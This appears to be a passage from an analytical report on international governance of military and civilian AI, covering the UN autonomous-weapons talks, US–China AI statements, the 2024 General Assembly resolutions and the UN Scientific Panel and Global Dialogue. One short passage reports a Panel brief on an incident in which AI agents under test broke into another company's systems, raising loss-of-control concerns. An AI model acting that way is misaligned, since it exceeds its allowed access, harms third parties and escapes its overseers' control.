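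- **The word "lethal".** China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep it. Most others wanted to drop it, because it might exempt weapons that injure people or destroy property.
- **The word "identify".** India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to require that a weapon identify targets as well as select and engage them, partly to keep guided missiles out. Britain, Switzerland and others thought this would make it too narrow.
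- **Human control.** Most states accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross argued that humanitarian law already requires it by implication. The United States regarded it as useful guidance on how to comply, not as an existing legal requirement.

The third dispute, over whether the law already requires human control, matters most. If it does, a treaty would only spell out the details. If it doesn't, an army can legally remove the officer today, as long as its attacks still meet the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

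Human rights have received little attention in Geneva because the convention deals with armed conflict. In May 2025, representatives of 96 states held two days of informal consultations in New York, where they could also discuss police use of autonomous weapons and the danger that armed groups might obtain them. Bruun and colleagues report that most states still preferred Geneva as the main forum.

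The General Assembly has also begun to consider military AI other than autonomous weapons. In December 2025 it voted by 167 to 5 to hold three days of informal exchanges in June 2026. These could cover software that proposes targets, which the talks on autonomous weapons leave out, but their purpose was to share views, not to write rules. The United States voted against this resolution and a separate one on autonomous weapons, which passed by 164 to 6. It had supported the previous year's resolution on autonomous weapons.

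### What governments decided on 21 November 2026

The experts finished their three-year task on 4 September 2026, when they adopted a final report by consensus. The convention's members then had to decide at a review conference in November whether to start negotiating a treaty. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes the two main proposals. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chairing the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a General Assembly committee for moving to negotiations. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against.

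The majority did not get its mandate for a treaty, because the convention's members decide by consensus and any one of them can block a proposal. The members agreed instead that the experts will draw up an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, says Russia blocked formal negotiations.

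Governments have postponed the most important question, whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, until the drafting is finished. They also have not agreed on which weapons to ban or how much human control to require. The consensus rule still applies, so any member can block the result in 2028.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the decision a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that there was no "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots considered the mandate diluted. The step is smaller than Thöni suggested. Under the 2023 mandate, the experts were to formulate "elements of an instrument" without prejudging whether it would be binding. They may now write the whole instrument, but whether it will be binding is still undecided.

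### A treaty or voluntary norms

Supporters of a treaty argue that governments wrote the laws of war for human decisions. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* points out that someone who activates an autonomous weapon probably won't know exactly whom or what it will hit. Without that knowledge, it is hard to make the judgements about a particular attack that distinction and proportionality require. Supporters also argue that it would be morally wrong for machines to target people autonomously, even if the machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, warned in August 2026 of "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines", as The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* reported.

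Russia replies that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms. The better arguments for norms are practical. Horowitz and Kahn warn that UN talks move so slowly that the rules may no longer fit the systems armies use by the time they are agreed, and that armies mostly want to learn how to use AI safely now. Governments can agree on norms more quickly and revise them more easily. The Political Declaration also won the support of 56 states in under two years, and it covers software that the treaty talks do not cover.

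Governments have disagreed for years about whether the law requires human control, which weakens Russia's claim that the law is clear. A treaty could settle the question for the states that join it and ban weapons whose effects nobody can predict. Norms remain better for testing, training and audits, where practice changes fast. Governments need both, and a treaty on weapons would not prevent them from agreeing on norms for the software that advises officers.

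A treaty may have to be negotiated outside the convention. Bruun and colleagues suggest the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, or a separate conference like those that produced the bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. China, Russia and the United States never joined either ban. Such a treaty would bind only the states that join, and they could later leave, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It could still influence other states by making a weapon harder to sell or to use alongside allies. JURIST cites a Stop Killer Robots count of 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to one, so there would be enough countries to begin.

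### What Trump and Xi agreed

China and the United States also discussed military AI directly in 2026, but put little in writing. After a summit in September, the United States announced an AI dialogue between the two countries and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

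The two governments' own accounts are vaguer. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China's account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". This wording could include military decisions but doesn't mention them.

The record is firmer for November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included this in its written account of their meeting. Grantland and colleagues describe the affirmation as an agreement on autonomous weapons, but it covered only nuclear weapons.

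Even if it were put in writing, the promise Bessent described would allow weapons to be used with very little human control. The officer who approves a building as a target every minute is "involved" in the decision, and a commander who switches on an autonomous weapon and leaves arguably is too. A useful agreement would have to specify what the human must know and be able to stop.

The incident channel may do more good. Fudan University's article warned in June that governments lacked stable ways to notify one another of incidents involving military AI, and that faster systems could turn a local clash into a crisis. If a software fault sends an American drone towards a Chinese ship, a quick explanation could prevent a battle. This would require the two governments to agree on what counts as an incident and to have military officers ready to answer at any hour.

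## The United Nations resolution of March 2024 and the bodies that followed

Two years before the United States and China set up their channel for AI incidents, each backed the other's proposal on civilian AI at the United Nations. On 21 March 2024 the 193-member General Assembly adopted the first of these, an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, without a vote. The United States had discussed the text with more than 120 countries, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The US representative told the Assembly that countries must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us". ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reported 123 co-sponsors, including China.

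### A call to stop using some systems

The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) deals mostly with development. Governments resolved to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, and to use the technology to meet the Sustainable Development Goals. But in paragraph 5 they went further on human rights than any of the summit declarations. They called on all member states and, "where applicable", others to "refrain from or cease the use of" two kinds of AI system:

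- systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law"
- systems that pose "undue risks to the enjoyment of human rights", especially for people in vulnerable situations

At the summits, governments promised to promote human rights or to address them. Here they asked one another to switch systems off.

Very few systems would fail the first test. Face recognition software that tracks protesters can also find a missing child, so a government can claim that lawful use is possible. The second test covers much more, but the Assembly did not define "undue", give examples or appoint anyone to decide. By contrast, President Biden's framework of October 2024 listed nine prohibited uses. No government appears to have announced that it was giving up a system because of paragraph 5.

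The asylum software in the earlier example would pass the first test, because the agency could repair the translation tool. Until it did, the software would probably fail the second, since asylum seekers are vulnerable and a wrong refusal can lead to their deaths. Paragraph 6 would help the applicant more. In it the Assembly encourages governments to promote notice and explanation when AI supports a decision about someone, human review of automated decisions, and redress for people harmed by them. Seven months later the United States left notice and redress for asylum applicants out of its framework for national security systems. The omission didn't contradict the resolution, because paragraph 6 applies only "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities.

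The Assembly also encouraged companies to act in line with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

The resolution is not binding. The Assembly can create UN bodies and decide the UN's budget, but it cannot oblige a member state to change its laws or stop using an AI system. In the resolution, member states jointly state that their existing human rights duties apply to AI at every stage, from "pre-design" to decommissioning.

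The resolution also covers only the "non-military domain", a term the Assembly did not define. Police forces, immigration offices and welfare agencies clearly fall within it, and civilian intelligence services probably do too. In that respect the resolution is broader than the Council of Europe's convention, which lets states leave out national security.

### China's resolution of July 2024

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), a resolution proposed by China. It had more than 140 sponsors and American support, and again passed without a vote. Capacity building here means giving poorer countries the training, equipment and knowledge to develop and use AI themselves.

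| | American resolution, March 2024 | Chinese resolution, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | AI capacity in developing countries |
| Human rights | States must respect, protect and promote them | States must respect them |
| Call to stop harmful uses | Yes | No |
| Business | Companies should follow the UN Guiding Principles | Countries should offer a "non-discriminatory business environment" |
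| Sharing technology | "On mutually agreed terms" | "On mutually agreed terms" |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |

Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called the two resolutions complementary. By co-sponsoring the first, China endorsed a text that describes freedom from arbitrary interference with privacy as a human right. This endorsement is slightly more significant because China has signed but never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which also protects privacy. The Chinese resolution also reaffirms the American one by name and repeats part of its definition of trustworthy AI, including respect for human rights and international law. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2024), issued that October with NSM-25, listed the American resolution's unanimous adoption and China's co-sponsorship among the administration's achievements.

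The United States supported China's appeal for an inclusive business environment, and China used that appeal to criticize American policy the same day. The US Treasury had just proposed to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. Fu told reporters that such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment and asked the United States to lift them. China also gained prestige from the vote. China Daily's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024), a story from the state news agency, presented it as evidence of China's "pivotal role". China later hosted a high-level meeting on the subject with Zambia.

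Neither government gave up much in return for these gains. The US Treasury still completed its investment rule in October 2024, and China does not appear to have changed how it uses surveillance technology. Developing countries got a text that encourages others to increase funding but sets no amounts or deadlines.

### A scientific panel and an annual meeting

In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy annexed to a broader UN text called the Pact for the Future. In it they decided to create a scientific panel on AI and to start a global dialogue on governing it. Diplomats then needed eleven months to agree on the details. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025, sets up the two bodies as follows:

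| | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss cooperation and share experience |
| Who takes part | 40 experts, serving personally for three years | All governments, with companies, researchers and civil society |
| Product | A yearly report without policy prescriptions, and shorter briefs | A summary by the two co-chairs |
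| Human rights in the mandate | Not mentioned | One of seven listed topics |
| International law in the mandate | Not mentioned | Mentioned under human oversight |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |

Governments argued most about how much influence they should have over the scientists. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a group of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His group wanted governments to have some say in the Panel's administration and more in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, and largely won. On the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments help set the questions and approve the summaries. That gives them a stake in the findings, but each cycle takes six or seven years, which would be too slow to be useful for AI.

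Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies from influencing the Panel. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest and allows no more than two from the same employer. Even so, Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Excluding them would have deprived the Panel of much of the available expertise, but disclosure alone is a weak safeguard when the Panel studies the technology those companies build. The resolution also left the Panel to set its own procedures, which Britain urged it to make public.

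### The American objection

The United States did not ask for a vote when the Assembly created the two bodies, although at the same meeting it demanded one on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states. Its position had hardened by 12 February 2026, when its representative demanded a vote on appointing the 40 experts António Guterres had recommended. According to the UN's record of the meeting, she called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the organisation to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying "to regulate or stifle" AI. The Assembly appointed the experts.

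The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) noted that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian expert because of his reported role at a state-owned bank.

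The American objection doesn't fit the Panel well, since the Panel cannot regulate anything or even prescribe policy. The list of core UN missions also includes human rights, which AI already affects. Duplication would have been a better objection, since Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, also became co-chair of the Panel, with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. But the Panel has a wider remit than the report and draws on more countries, and two of its members are American.

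### What the Panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the vote. In a chapter on human rights, information and democracy, the Panel found that AI lets governments and businesses monitor whole populations person by person. It also warned that concentrating computing power and data in a few firms and countries creates a risk of authoritarianism. By its figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%.

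In discussing remedies, the experts noted that many systems that make decisions about people are too opaque for those people to hold anyone accountable, as in the asylum example. The experts considered human rights due diligence and impact assessments promising, and cited an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities that produced a practical method for such assessments. They counted over 40 types of governance instrument but found little evidence about which ones work.

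The Panel's evidence on language is relevant to asylum. Machine translation from Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" and smallpox into syphilis. Similar mistakes could make an honest refugee's account sound absurd. The Panel concluded that AI is not ready for high-stakes use unless someone has adapted and tested it for the relevant language and culture.

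The experts did not recommend policies, but they called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. The idea is sensible, though readers may reasonably discount it a little because it comes from a UN body. The mandate also excluded military AI, so the Panel can study police surveillance but not how armies choose targets.

At the launch, Guterres told governments not to delay setting shared rules, because the further AI advances without them, the less say people will have (UN News, 2026). In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It discussed a recent incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. The Panel warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee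 human control of more capable agents.

### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives the attendance as more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The EU's diplomatic service put attendance at more than 4,200 people from over 170 countries.

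The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. In these, Brookings reports, governments were the only group that ranked capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This is not surprising, since developing countries form a large majority of UN members, and it helps to explain why a universal forum spends less time on frontier risks than the first summits did.

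The United States took part at working level. Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The European Commission's representative warned against a race to the bottom. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, wanted developers and governments to build equality, accountability and human oversight into AI from the design stage, according to UNTV CH's *GENEVA / AI SAFETY ACCOUNTABILITY* (2026).

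The result was a co-chairs' summary that governments did not negotiate. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital technology office (ODET), lists four areas of "emerging convergence": AI's promise and wider effects, the gaps between countries, human rights, and the need for cooperation. On human rights, the co-chairs found that respecting, protecting and promoting them "must be considered" throughout the life of an AI system. The Assembly had gone further in 2024, stating that governments must respect, protect and promote them. The co-chairs were only describing a discussion and could not weaken a resolution, but the UN's newest text on the subject should not be softer than its first, from two years earlier.

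Participants in a Brookings discussion that July thought the Dialogue had given governments in the Global South their first real chance to shape AI governance, but some found the Dialogue abstract. The Freedom Online Coalition, the group of governments for which the Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke, welcomed the meeting and wanted the process grounded in international human rights law. CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue* lists unlawful surveillance and censorship among the dangers the coalition named.

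### Every country, or only allies

In October 2024 the White House was pursuing both approaches. Its fact sheet that month praised the unanimous UN resolution and announced Biden's plan for a framework with allies.

Guterres argued for a universal forum at the Dialogue on the grounds that every country should have a seat (ITU, 2026). Models from two countries affect people in all the others, and governments are more likely to accept rules they helped to write. Before the February vote, the developing countries' group similarly called for "fair inclusion" in shaping how the world governs AI. In *UN rights chief*, Sharma (2026) reported from New Delhi that Türk considers the effects of AI ultimately a question of power. If so, leaving the decisions to the few countries that already have the technology would make the problem worse.

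One objection to a universal forum is that it has to include governments that abuse AI. A 2022 report by the UN human rights office described intrusive electronic surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. China rejected the report, and two years later it co-sponsored the resolution, which calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. This was easy for China to support because the resolution names no specific practices and nobody checks compliance. A government can also cite its sponsorship as proof of good intentions.

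But keeping such governments out doesn't protect the people they watch. If China had stayed outside, foreign diplomats would have had one fewer text to quote to it. Membership in allied groups doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. The United States belonged to most of them when it repealed its own checks on national security AI.

The size of a forum seems to affect how detailed and legally binding its texts are more than whether they mention human rights. All 193 UN members accepted paragraph 5, while the ten members of the Network, mostly democracies, left human rights out of their mission statement. The Council of Europe's convention, which far fewer states negotiated, requires the notice and redress that the Assembly only encouraged, although it is not yet in force.

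Smaller groups are usually faster. Bengio's team published its interim safety report six months after the Bletchley summit, whereas the UN took 21 months to get from the Compact to the Panel's first report. Most of that time went to diplomacy; the experts' work took less than five months. Now that the Panel exists, it can work quickly, as its September brief showed.

Allied forums that depend on one country are also less durable than they look. Biden's planned framework lapsed after he left office. The Panel survived American opposition because the Assembly can decide by majority, whereas any member can block a result in the UN weapons talks. But a forum that the United States resists will struggle to influence the companies that build most frontier models, and participants in the Brookings discussion agreed that American engagement would improve any multilateral forum's chances.

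The United States and China, which each sponsored a UN resolution on AI in 2024, have since built their own groups. The United States leads Pax Silica, a partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and rare minerals, which had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. At that summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The organization had no Western members and few African ones, and some participants in the Brookings discussion considered it more for show than a source of clear commitments. Neither group is a substitute for the UN on human rights, and together they may push other governments to choose a side.

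Allied governments can do more for rights by working together within the United Nations, as the Freedom Online Coalition has begun to do. They will have an opportunity in May 2027, when the second Dialogue meets in New York. Its co-chairs must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities, which would carry more weight than a summary. The coalition's 41 members could propose examples of systems that fail the tests in paragraph 5, such as software that selects people for detention by ethnicity. Some governments would resist, but they would have to explain why a system they had agreed in principle not to use should not be listed. In the session that opens in September 2027, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue. The United States can vote against them again but has no veto in the Assembly.
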